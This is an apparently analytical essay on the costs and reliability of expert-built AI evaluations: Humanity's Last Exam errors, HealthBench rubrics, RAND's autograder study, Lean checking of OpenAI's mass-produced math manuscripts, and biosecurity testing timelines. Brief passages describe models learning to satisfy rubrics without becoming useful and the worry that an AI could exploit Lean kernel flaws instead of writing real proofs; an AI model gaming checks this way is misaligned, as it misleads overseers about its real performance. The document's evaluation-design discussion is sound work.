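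Hiring employees makes more sense where the work is steady. If an outside firm charges 40% more per hour than an employee costs, a full-time employee paid for 2,000 hours a year is cheaper once the lab has more than about 1,430 hours of work for them. A company that wants to sell a chatbot to banks might easily have that much work for a credit analyst, but probably not for a specialist in rare heart conditions. It could employ the analyst, hire the cardiologist through an outside firm, and have its own staff compare a sample of each person's verdicts with a second expert's.

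Musk has also turned to experts the company already employs for other reasons. Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* (2026) reports that in August 2026 he told SpaceX staff Grok would train on internal company data, including their own contributions. This could give Grok many examples of skilled engineering without recruiting more experts. But old design reports don't include ratings of Grok's new answers about rocket valves, so the company would have to take engineers away from their rocket work to get those ratings.

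## Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench

When an engineer rates one of Grok's answers, xAI learns about that answer only, but a lab can reuse a test written by experts on every later model. A mistake in the test, however, distorts every later score. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and HealthBench both depend on expert work but use it differently. HLE's reviewers spent a few minutes on each of thousands of questions with fixed answers. HealthBench's physicians wrote a rubric for each of its medical conversations, and a model grader applies the rubrics.

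### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company, created HLE because leading models were scoring above 90% on older tests such as MMLU. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (*Nature*, 2026) describes how they built it. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote questions in more than 100 subjects. Each question needed a short answer that a program could check, and an explanation of why the answer was right. The organisers paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also be a co-author of the paper.

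Before submitting a question, contributors had to try it on several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1. A short-answer question qualified only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still qualify if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this test and went to human reviewers.

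One to three reviewers, all with graduate degrees in the relevant fields, scored each question and suggested improvements. Organisers and expert reviewers then approved the final set. They published 2,500 questions and kept others private to detect models trained on the public ones.

In *Humanity's Last Exam*, the preprint of the *Nature* paper, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) give the length of a review as three to five minutes. Reviewers did not have to verify a question's full explanation if that would take more than five minutes. They mainly checked whether the question followed the guidelines, so the accuracy of the answer depended heavily on the person who wrote it.

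Spending five minutes reviewing each of the 2,500 published questions would take about 208 hours and cost about $23,000 at Mercor's average of $110 an hour. Spending two hours on each would take 5,000 hours and cost $550,000, slightly more than the $500,000 prize fund. The organisers also had to review questions they later rejected. A five-minute review of all 13,000 questions takes about 1,080 hours, most of it spent on questions that never appeared in the public test. The organisers could have kept the quick reviews for choosing questions and then paid for a long check of the ones they chose.

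### Why defeating the models favours wrong answers

The models are counted as failing a question when their answers differ from the contributor's. This can happen because the question is hard or because the models are right and the contributor is wrong. Suppose contributors write 10,000 questions and give the wrong answer to 5% of them. Suppose also that the models solve 85% of the questions the contributors answered correctly, and give the same wrong answer as the contributor on only 5% of the rest.

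| Contributor's answer | Questions written | Questions that defeat the models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9,500 | 1,425 |
| Wrong | 500 | 475 |

The filter raises the share of wrong answers from 5% to 25%. In this example 19% of the questions pass, which is close to the rate in HLE, where 13,000 of 70,000 attempts passed, although some attempts may have been new versions of the same question. Better models raise the share of wrong answers further. If they solved 95% of the sound questions, only 475 of those would pass, and half of all the questions that passed would have wrong answers.

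Contributors could also revise a question and try again. The organisers encouraged revisions, such as adding more answer choices, when a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. Such revisions make lucky guesses less likely, but a contributor who keeps revising until every model fails may end up with a question that is ambiguous instead of difficult.

The scoring cannot catch these mistakes. A model grader, o3-mini, compares each tested model's final answer with the contributor's, and its instructions forbid it to solve the problem or argue for a different answer. If the contributor's answer is wrong, a tested model earns the point only by giving the same wrong answer.

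### FutureHouse's audit and the organisers' reply

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific papers, noticed errors in HLE when it tried its agents on the chemistry and biology questions. In 2025 it audited 321 of the text-only questions in these subjects. The agents searched the literature, and a team of biologists and chemists judged the answers and explanations. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reports that published, peer-reviewed evidence directly contradicted 29% of the answers.

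FutureHouse gave this figure a 95% margin of error of ±3.7 points. A margin that small would require a random sample of about 580 questions, but HLE has only about 450 in these subjects. The 3.7 is probably a standard error, which would fit a sample of about 150 questions and give a 95% range of roughly 22% to 36%.

A question about single-dose ampoules, which are sealed glass containers of medicine, shows why the audit needed experts as well as agents. According to HLE's answer, an ampoule opened in a sterile environment remains usable for one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the US standard as allowing an hour only for vials and requiring immediate use of ampoules. FutureHouse found a set of slides that could give the impression that the hour applies to both, and noted that AI search tools often make this mistake. An audit that relied on such a tool alone might have confirmed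 the wrong answer.

In other cases it is harder to say who is right. One question asks what adult snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, have been recorded eating. The choices are nectar, fungus, three foods from New Zealand plants, and two combinations of these. HLE's answer is nectar. The contributor explains that several papers record snakeflies feeding on it, and that the New Zealand foods can't be right because nobody has found a snakefly in New Zealand.

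FutureHouse could not find those records. It cited a study of insects' stomach contents that found aphids and some pollen but no nectar, and a review that reported nectar feeding only in related insects. The organisers generally defend such questions by saying that some are about the most plausible of the available choices, while outside reviewers look for proof of an open-ended answer. Nectar may well be the best choice on the list, but the question is about what people have recorded, so the answer still needs at least one record. A reviewer with five minutes would have had little chance of finding one.

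The organisers did their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and estimated that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The rate rose to 25% when one expert's disagreement was enough to count against a question. They said this method was close to FutureHouse's and gave a similar result. They argued that several reviewers and a reply from the question's author are necessary, because one reviewer may know of a decades-old paper that the others have missed. Some questions also draw on contributors' own experiments, which a literature search may not find.

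Counting every dissent can greatly exaggerate the error rate. Suppose 15% of the answers are wrong and three reviewers find all of them, but each reviewer also mistakenly disputes 5% of the correct answers. Treating an answer as wrong whenever any reviewer objects would give an error rate of about 27%. Seeking consensus can understate the rate, because the question's author has thought about it for longest and has a reason to defend the answer, so a reviewer who can't find the decisive paper may give way even when the author is wrong.

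The organisers estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public set. They had students from leading US universities fully solve a sample of 200 questions, removed or revised questions with similar faults, and repeated this with another 200. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about five points either way. Even at the organisers' lower estimates, a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 85% on the full test, or 82% on the biology, chemistry and health questions.

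### Corrections to the test by 2026

After publication, the organisers paid people to report errors and checked each report by hand, consulting the question's author where appropriate. They also removed questions whose answers were easy to find online, and announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep updating. FutureHouse published its own vetted set of 149 chemistry and biology questions.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, was the most extensive revision and covered all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation separately, and several leading models attempted each question eight times. In-house experts then decided which questions to keep unchanged. If a question seemed fixable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, and an in-house expert chose one or combined them.

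This process left 668 questions unchanged and revised 1,143. The remaining 689 are still uncertain, and each has a label describing the expertise needed to settle it. Uncertainty was most common outside the laboratory sciences and mathematics. For most of the engineering and humanities questions that did not pass the first check, the experts could not decide whether the question itself was sound.

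Some of the 1,143 revisions changed only the explanation, so not all of them corrected wrong answers. The effect on scores better indicates how many mattered. On questions without images, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gained 38 points where the wording or answer had changed and about 10 points overall. This implies that the changed questions made up about 26% of the total.

After the corrections, GPT-5.2 scored 52% on the changed questions and, by the same arithmetic, about 40% on the others. The filter should produce this gap, because questions with sound answers had to be hard to get into HLE, while faulty ones could get in even if they were fairly easy. Alternatively, the corrections may have favoured the models' answers, since models took part in the checking. Alibaba also makes two of the eight models it tested, though only one of them, Qwen3-Max, was in the main comparison, and it gained no more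 than most of its competitors.

The corrections raised the scores of all seven models in the main comparison by about 8 to 12 points but didn't change their ranking. The gap between Google's Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 shrank from 7 points to 5. A lab could have used the faulty version to find the best of these models, but it would have underestimated how much expert knowledge they had.

### HealthBench: writing the standard instead of the answer

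OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 to test what questions with one short answer can't, such as whether a chatbot handles a conversation with a frightened patient well. OpenAI and 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries produced 5,000 conversations in 49 languages, covering 26 medical specialties, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Each conversation ends with a message from the user, and the model under test writes the reply.

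The physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, or about ten for each conversation. According to TechRound, a criterion can be worth up to 10 points or carry a penalty for harmful advice. A model, GPT-4.1, checks whether a reply meets each criterion. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible, as OpenAI explains in HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025).

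The following rubric is invented but works the same way. A user writes that their father has taken 1 g of paracetamol every four hours for three days because of back pain, and asks whether this is all right.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Says that 6 g a day is more than the usual maximum of 4 g | +10 |
| Tells him to get urgent medical advice today, even if he feels well | +9 |
| Asks about alcohol, liver disease and other medicines that contain paracetamol | +6 |
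| Uses plain language | +3 |
| Suggests waiting to see whether symptoms appear | −8 |

A reply can earn at most 28 points. If it warns about the dose, asks about liver disease and uses plain language, but suggests waiting for symptoms, it earns 10 + 6 + 3 − 8 = 11 points and scores 0.39. If it does the same three things but mentions neither waiting nor getting urgent advice, it scores 0.68, which looks respectable even though the reply omits the advice that might save the man's liver. A lab should therefore report how often a model fails the most important criteria, as well as its average score.

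Applying this rubric requires no knowledge of paracetamol poisoning, because the grader only has to check whether the reply tells the man to get urgent advice. This is much easier than noticing the omission unprompted, where model graders did hardly better than chance.

The Decoder reports that OpenAI's grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. This is a reasonable standard but not a very high one, because pairs of physicians disagreed in 22.5% of HealthBench cases. A grader that meets it could still disagree with any one physician on about a fifth of the criteria. OpenAI also released a 3,671-conversation version of the test that includes only criteria that a majority of several physicians had endorsed.

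### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026 OpenAI released *HealthBench Professional*, by Soskin Hicks, Trofimov, Singhal and colleagues, a successor to HealthBench for the questions that clinicians ask. It covers advice on patient care, writing and documentation, and medical research. Physicians wrote the conversations with ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot for medical staff. At least three physicians wrote and settled each rubric over three rounds of review.

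Those rounds matter because OpenAI chose the conversations partly for being difficult for its current models, which creates the same risk as HLE's filter. If a rubric requires something unnecessary, good replies score badly and the conversation looks difficult. Three physicians who repeatedly discuss a rubric are much more likely to find such a mistake than HLE's reviewers, who had only a few minutes.

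OpenAI says its models beat doctors on both tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 did better on the newer one even when the doctors had unlimited time and web access. The models probably write very good replies, but scoring by rubric may also favour them. A doctor might answer the paracetamol question in two plain sentences, saying the dose is too high and the father should go to hospital now. That reply meets three of the four positive criteria and scores 22 out of 28, or 0.79. A chatbot that covers all four in six paragraphs scores 1.0, even if a worried son or daughter would act faster on the doctor's version.

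### What a rubric saves

Suppose a physician takes an hour to write a rubric and ten minutes to grade a reply by hand. Writing 5,000 rubrics takes 5,000 hours, the same as spending two hours checking each HLE question. Grading one model's 5,000 replies by hand takes about 830 hours. Writing rubrics therefore takes more physician time than hand grading if a lab tests five models or fewer, and less if it tests about seven or more, not counting any time spent checking the automated grader. A lab that tests a new version every two weeks would reach its seventh in about three months.

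Rubrics also make it practical to grade many replies to the same message. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that models' worst-case scores on HealthBench were about a third below their averages, and that models behaved unreliably in emergencies. Physicians would need over 8,000 hours per model to measure worst-case scores by hand with ten replies to each message, while the automated grader needs only more computing.

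At 17 minutes each, the lab's 500 physician reviews take about 140 hours, in which the physicians could instead write about 140 rubrics. That is too few to cover everything patients ask, but it could cover drug doses and urgent symptoms, where mistakes do the most harm.

### RAND's comparison of grading methods

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, compared five ways for a grader to use a rubric. It tested them on school essays, answers to biology questions, records of AI agents trying to order DNA, and replies to harmful requests. Experts or trained human raters had already scored all of these.

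The simplest method gives the grader the whole rubric and asks for a score in a single step. The others add work:

- A model rewrites the rubric to make it clearer before the grader uses it.
- The grader checks a list of items one at a time and adds up the results.
- A model splits the rubric into smaller criteria, and a program adjusts how much each one counts.
- A program repeatedly changes the grader's instructions and keeps the changes that work best on artificial examples.

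Dev and colleagues measured how far each grader's scores were from the human scores, as a share of the scale. The single-step method was generally the most accurate. Rewriting the rubric and adjusting the instructions often added errors, partly because the changes suited the artificial examples better than the real ones. Splitting the rubric into smaller criteria was consistently less accurate. Checking items one at a time had no consistent advantage, though it may help smaller models or with long lists.

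In the report's main result, the single-step method reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline graders. These baselines were smaller or older models that used the same single-step rubrics, so the reduction mostly reflects the choice of model. The comparison of the five methods on the same models is better evidence for using a simple method.

HealthBench's grader judges each criterion separately. If grading each reply in a single step worked as well, testing a model would take 5,000 calls to the grader instead of 48,562. RAND's results make this worth trying but don't settle it. They cover GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, smaller versions of both, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but no models that reason at length before answering. Separate verdicts also let the lab see which criterion a reply failed, which it can't tell from a single score.

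RAND also compared the grader with people without expertise. Using the same rubrics as the grader, three administrative assistants graded 47 essays, and three research assistants with at most introductory college biology graded 48 biology answers, taking about five minutes for each answer. In several cases the grader was at least as accurate as they were, at less than a thousandth of the cost. This evidence is preliminary because only three people did each task, but it suggests that once experts have written a good rubric, a lab gains little by paying generalists to apply it. Physicians should still check a sample of the grader's verdicts and correct the average for the grader's errors.

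### Where a rubric fails

A rubric can't penalise a mistake that its writers did not foresee. Suppose a chatbot gives the father perfect advice about paracetamol but then recommends ibuprofen for his back, although he mentioned earlier that he takes a blood thinner. Taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner can cause serious bleeding, but the rubric has no criterion about ibuprofen, so the reply scores 1.0. Higher scores don't make such mistakes less likely, and comparing the grader with physicians who use the same rubric won't reveal them.

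To find these mistakes, a physician has to read some high-scoring replies without the rubric and judge whether they are safe. Reviewing 100 replies at ten minutes each takes about 17 hours. If the physician finds four serious faults that no criterion covers, about 4% of high-scoring replies probably have such a fault, though the true share could be from about 1% to 10%. The physician can also turn each fault into a new criterion, which applies to every later model. HLE answers can be corrected in the same way, but each correction improves only one question.

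Models can also learn to satisfy a rubric without becoming more useful. If a lab rewards replies for meeting criteria, the chatbot may learn to ask about alcohol, liver disease and other medicines in every reply, even one about a sprained ankle. The programs that learned to pass two simple tests but failed most of the others went wrong in a similar way. HealthBench's conversations and rubrics are public, so developers can also train on them unintentionally. HLE's private questions offer some protection against this. A medical lab could likewise keep a fifth of its rubrics out of training and check whether scores on the rest rise faster.

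Medical advice also changes. Recent guidelines extend breast screening to women in their forties, so an older criterion that rewards telling a 42-year-old to wait until 50 would now penalise the better reply. The error would grow as models learned the new guidance, and the lab might conclude that its chatbot was getting worse. If 5% of HealthBench's criteria went out of date each year, physicians would have to revise about 2,400 of them. At five minutes each, that would take around 200 hours a year, about as long as reviewing every HLE question once at the same pace. Finding the outdated criteria would take longer unless the physicians had recorded which guideline each one came from.

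## Checking mathematics and biosecurity evaluations

For a first check, mathematicians can use a program that rejects a proof if any step doesn't follow, which is more complete than checking against a rubric. Biosecurity evaluators, who test whether an AI model could help someone cause harm with a disease or toxin, have no such program. Their cheapest tests are also becoming less useful as models improve.

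### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that it withdrew three the next day. One contained a sign error, and the other two depended on it. According to 凤凰网's *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷* (2026), a Chinese news report, the manuscript's own convention called for −1 where the model used +1. With the correct sign, a count that had to be zero for the proof to work was not zero. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts.

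Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. Reading the papers costs more. OpenAI later pledged $5 million to help mathematicians with such work, and theHigherGeometer (2026), who posts on a social network for mathematicians, calculated that this came to about $7,000 a paper, or perhaps seven days of an expert consultant's time. At $1,000 for an eight-hour day, reading one paper for 20 hours would cost $2,500.

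### What a proof checker settles

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic or from something already proved. This helps because no mathematician can personally check every result they use, a problem that Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, reports that about 45% of OpenAI's manuscripts came with some Lean code. The three withdrawn papers had none.

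The kernel checks the proof of whatever statement the code contains, which may differ from the statement in the paper. By Fermat's Last Theorem, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. Xena gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but allows zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a statement, although nobody could prove it.

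A mistake that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous. If someone accidentally added the condition that *c* is smaller than *a*, the theorem would be trivially true, and the kernel would accept a proof of a few lines. Someone who knows both Lean and the mathematics has to notice that the condition does not belong.

How long that takes varies widely. One of OpenAI's papers proves that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how prime numbers are spaced, all lie outside a region that nobody had been able to rule out. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement takes nine lines and uses a standard definition, which leaves little room for error. By contrast, the company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully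 checked all the most intricate definitions. The best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem, since a wrong definition would probably have made it false.

Lean code can also prove less than the paper claims. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more than this, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the kernel had checked the whole result.

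Running the check usually takes little computing power, but there are exceptions. Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines, and the post's author ran out of memory trying to compile it. Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Checking the checker

The kernel is itself a program, so it can have bugs. In August 2026 Lean's developers published two reports on flaws in it, after AI agents had become very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit such a flaw instead of writing a real proof. Breitner (2026) calls this concern theoretical in *Riemann con leche* and has not seen an agent try such an exploit without being asked to.

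The developers responded by adding checkers that are unlikely to fail in the same way. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional kernels. Under Breitner's supervision, Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. Because a bug in Lean's own compiler could still affect con-leche, Breitner used AI to translate it into the programming language Rust, whose compiler is unlikely to have the same bug. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out in November 2026, mathematicians rechecked it with con-leche.

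A lab with several model graders would get much less protection from the same approach, because model graders tend to share mistakes. Kernels apply exact rules, so only a programming mistake can make them wrong.

con-leche checks all of Mathlib, the main library of mathematics formalised in Lean, in about 100 seconds. At that price there is no reason to check only a sample, as US laboratories do when they re-read a tenth of their negative smears.

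### The hours left for mathematicians

At 45%, about 325 of the 722 papers have code and 397 do not. If a mathematician needs 20 hours to check a proof, the papers without code need about 7,900 hours. Papers with code also need human time. The table assumes that 13% of them (38 out of 290) leave out the main theorem and need a full reading, and that comparing the formal and written statements takes two hours for each of the others.

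| Work for mathematicians | Papers | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read proofs that have no code | 397 | 20 | 7,940 |
| Read proofs whose code omits the main theorem | 43 | 20 | 860 |
| Compare the formal statement with the paper | 282 | 2 | 564 |

The total is about 9,400 hours, compared with 14,400 if nobody had written any code, so the checker saves about a third of the work. Formalising another 200 papers would save 3,600 more hours, because each would take two hours instead of 20. OpenAI could do this itself, since its model writes Lean, and mathematicians can now do it too. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to check their own papers.

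Twenty hours is a convenient assumption, and many papers would take far longer to check. One example is the 62-page manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can determine if an equation has a solution in fractions. Its proof also depends on two other new results in the same release, so a checker would have to verify those too.

The three withdrawals cover only errors found within a day, so they resemble escalated answers more than an audit sample and can't be used to estimate how many other papers are wrong. If mathematicians fully checked a random 40 of the 397 papers without code and found two with fatal errors, the best estimate would be 5%, or about 20 papers, though the true share could be anywhere from under 1% to 17%. This check would take 800 hours, and other researchers would then know how cautiously to use the rest.

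### How mathematicians choose what to read

Mathematicians gave much of their early attention to the most famous problems instead of working through the list in order. More than three dozen gave The Verge their reactions within days, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). The paper on the zeta function was one of the first to get attention. Someone outside OpenAI repeated its Lean check, and a follow-up paper soon appeared. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) reports that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said a human author would have won an instant Fields Medal for the zeta function paper.

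Leech and colleagues assessed the leading results by asking how significant and original each one is, and whether it has a formal proof, leads to further work and has practical uses. Lean can help answer only the question about formal proof. The zeta function result scores very highly on significance but not at all on practical use, because the algorithms it would improve already have fast alternatives.

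Choosing papers by fame is reasonable, but it can leave out papers that several others rely on. Suppose two papers without code each have a 5% chance of a fatal error, and two more papers rely on the first while none relies on the second. A 20-hour reading of the first protects three results, while the same time spent on the second protects only one. In the case of the sign error, one careful reading of the faulty paper could have kept all three affected results out of the release.

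On 15 October the Simons Foundation (2026) announced a $15 million effort with OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians with the results. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI is giving $5 million plus models and computing, while Anthropic's $5 million includes computing and access to Claude. The money goes to workshops, conferences and similar activities. At $125 an hour, $5 million would pay for 40,000 hours of reading, five times what the papers without code need in the example. The main constraint is how few people can follow a particular proof. If eight of the papers fall in a field that only four people know well, each of them would have to spend 40 hours reading, whatever the pay.

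Mathematicians also want to understand a proof, beyond checking that it is correct. Terence Tao argues that proofs are going from scarce to abundant, and that people's ability to verify and understand them may not keep up. Justin Solomon of MIT said he gave up within the first few pages of OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A mathematician who understands a method can use it on another problem, and checking a proof in Lean does not provide that understanding. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes how Axiom divides the work between an AI system that writes the formal proof, a separate checker that verifies it, and human mathematicians who write the explanation.

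OpenAI changed its approach later in October, when it announced three more discoveries. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the company calls such manuscripts "raw research data". This time it asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who organise groups to understand each result, and it took their advice on how to release the work. A shepherd may achieve more in a week by recruiting five suitable readers than by reading alone.

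Not everyone wants formal checking to go as fast as possible. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort but warn that a poor one would waste resources and probably do lasting damage. Long sets of definitions, such as Axiom's 5,600 lines, could be one source of that damage. If later proofs build on a definition that nobody has read, a mistake in it could affect all of them even though they would still pass the kernel.

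### How labs test for biological risk

A biosecurity evaluator can't write a program that proves a model is safe, because whether the model's advice would help someone depends on what that person already knows, what equipment they have and whether they would recognise a mistake. Labs therefore combine three kinds of test, which use experts at different stages.

| Test | Who or what grades it | How long it takes | What experts do |
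|---|---|---|---|
| Automated question set | A program, using an answer key | Hours | Write and check the questions beforehand |
| Expert red-teaming | The experts who question the model | Days or weeks | Choose the questions and judge the replies |
| Trial with novices | Experts using a rubric, or the results of laboratory work | Days to months | Design the tasks and grade the results |

As a first pass, a lab can run the question set on every version of a model, paying only for computing, and call in experts when the score passes a threshold, such as the average score of human specialists. Red-teaming can uncover dangers that the question writers did not foresee, but its results depend heavily on who does it and how long they have. A trial with novices comes closest to measuring the actual risk, because it compares people who have the model with people who have only the internet.

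In May 2025, Anthropic described a trial in its system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety document published with the model. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for obtaining a biological weapon, and an outside firm graded the plans with a detailed rubric. Participants with internet access alone averaged 25%, while those who also had Claude averaged 63%.

Laboratory work gave a different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI models on a series of laboratory tasks. About 5% of those with the models (four people) completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those without (five people). With so few completions, the trial could not have detected even a doubling of the success rate. The group with models did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks.

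These results are compatible, since a person can write a much better plan with a model's help and still be unable to carry it out. Like a count of interval cancers, the laboratory result doesn't depend on an expert's opinion, but it comes with a similar delay. The work took place in the summer of 2025, so it provides little evidence about models released in late 2026, which may be much better at diagnosing what went wrong in an experiment.

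### When models outscore virologists

In April 2025 the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and its partners published the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts. Later that year xAI reported a score of about 60% for Grok 4.

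The experts' low average is partly due to strict scoring. Each question lists several statements, and a person gets the point only by identifying every true one and no false ones. If a question had five statements and an expert judged each correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others, the expert would get all five right only about 22% of the time. By the same calculation, o3's score corresponds to judging 85% of statements correctly. The gap between 74% and 85% is still considerable, but less dramatic than the twofold gap in scores.

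Once leading models pass the experts' average, that threshold no longer helps decide which of them need more testing. All of them go to the experts, so it saves no expert time. Lean stays useful as models improve, because a proof with a gap is no easier to get past its kernel when a better model wrote it.

Experts who score lower than the model can still improve the test. If a model scores 60%, its answers differ from the answer key on about 129 of the 322 questions. Two virologists could spend half an hour together on each of these, deciding whether the model or the key is wrong. They should write down their own view before they see the model's reasoning, so that a convincing wrong answer does not sway them. The review would take about 130 hours of their combined time. It would show whether the model has nearly reached the highest possible score, which also had to be checked for Humanity's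 Last Exam after publication.

Experts also have practical knowledge that written questions tend to leave out. A virologist who has trained students can say which steps beginners usually fail and whether a model's advice would have helped them through. They can notice when a model's correct answer would be useless to anyone without years of practice. They can also design trials in which success depends on what people do in the laboratory. A lab with a fixed number of virologist hours should probably move them from answering test questions to this work, since remeasuring the human baseline is of little use when models are far above it.

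### Secrecy, clearance and release dates

Anyone with a suitable computer can download a Lean proof and check it. Biosecurity evaluators can't publish their work so freely, because a transcript in which a model gives dangerous help could itself be dangerous. Publishing the questions would also let developers train on them, deliberately or not. As a result, few people can check an evaluator's verdict. If the assessment involves classified information, those people also need government security clearance, and a lab can't quickly hire more of them by raising pay.

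Release dates further reduce the time available for checking. According to the system card quoted in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, eight days that included a weekend. Suppose five biologists each worked eight hours a day on the six weekdays and needed half an hour to judge a long answer. In those 240 hours, they could judge 240 answers from each version, or 120 if two biologists read each answer to measure how often they disagree.

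Other evaluators have had similar deadlines. METR, a group that tests models for dangerous capabilities, had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before the model's launch. An evaluator who hasn't finished by release day has to report on the work done so far, whereas a content moderation team that falls behind can let its queue grow. A trial like the one with 153 novices cannot fit into such a period, so pre-release testing has to rely mostly on question sets and red-teaming.

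When time is short, outside experts can check how the lab did its own tests instead of repeating them. METR (2025) did this for gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download. OpenAI had trained a version for misuse to see how dangerous it could become, and METR reviewed the method. OpenAI listed in the model's documentation which outside recommendations it had adopted and why. A review like this can improve every test that uses the method, but the reviewers still have to trust the lab to report its results accurately.

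OpenAI also reviewed METR's account before publication. METR had compared a draft of OpenAI's paper with the final version, as evidence of how the company had responded to its advice on setting clear risk thresholds. OpenAI considers drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the comparison. METR did so and said that its conclusions had not changed, but readers lost a way to judge what METR's review had achieved.

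### The agreements of autumn 2026

OpenAI says in a post on external testing that outside assessors provide "additional protections against self-confirmation". That protection is weak if the assessors have only a week with the model and the lab decides what they may publish. Agreements made in autumn 2026 give some evaluators longer and closer access. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff had access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

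OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with agreements for Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The four organisations examine how well OpenAI's models are aligned with its intentions, how well its safeguards work and how it monitors its systems. Each works within an agreed scope, in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. The protocols also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. The assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

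Evaluators who already know a lab's systems can start work as soon as a new model is ready, and they can see problems that don't show up in its answers. But none of these five agreements is with a biosecurity specialist. METR may find that a safeguard is easy to get around but be unable to judge whether the information it protects would help a novice in a laboratory.

Labs could make similar arrangements with virologists. If security checks and training take four weeks, a virologist the lab first contacts when the model is ready will miss an eight-day test. One who completed the checks and training months earlier could spend all eight days on the model.
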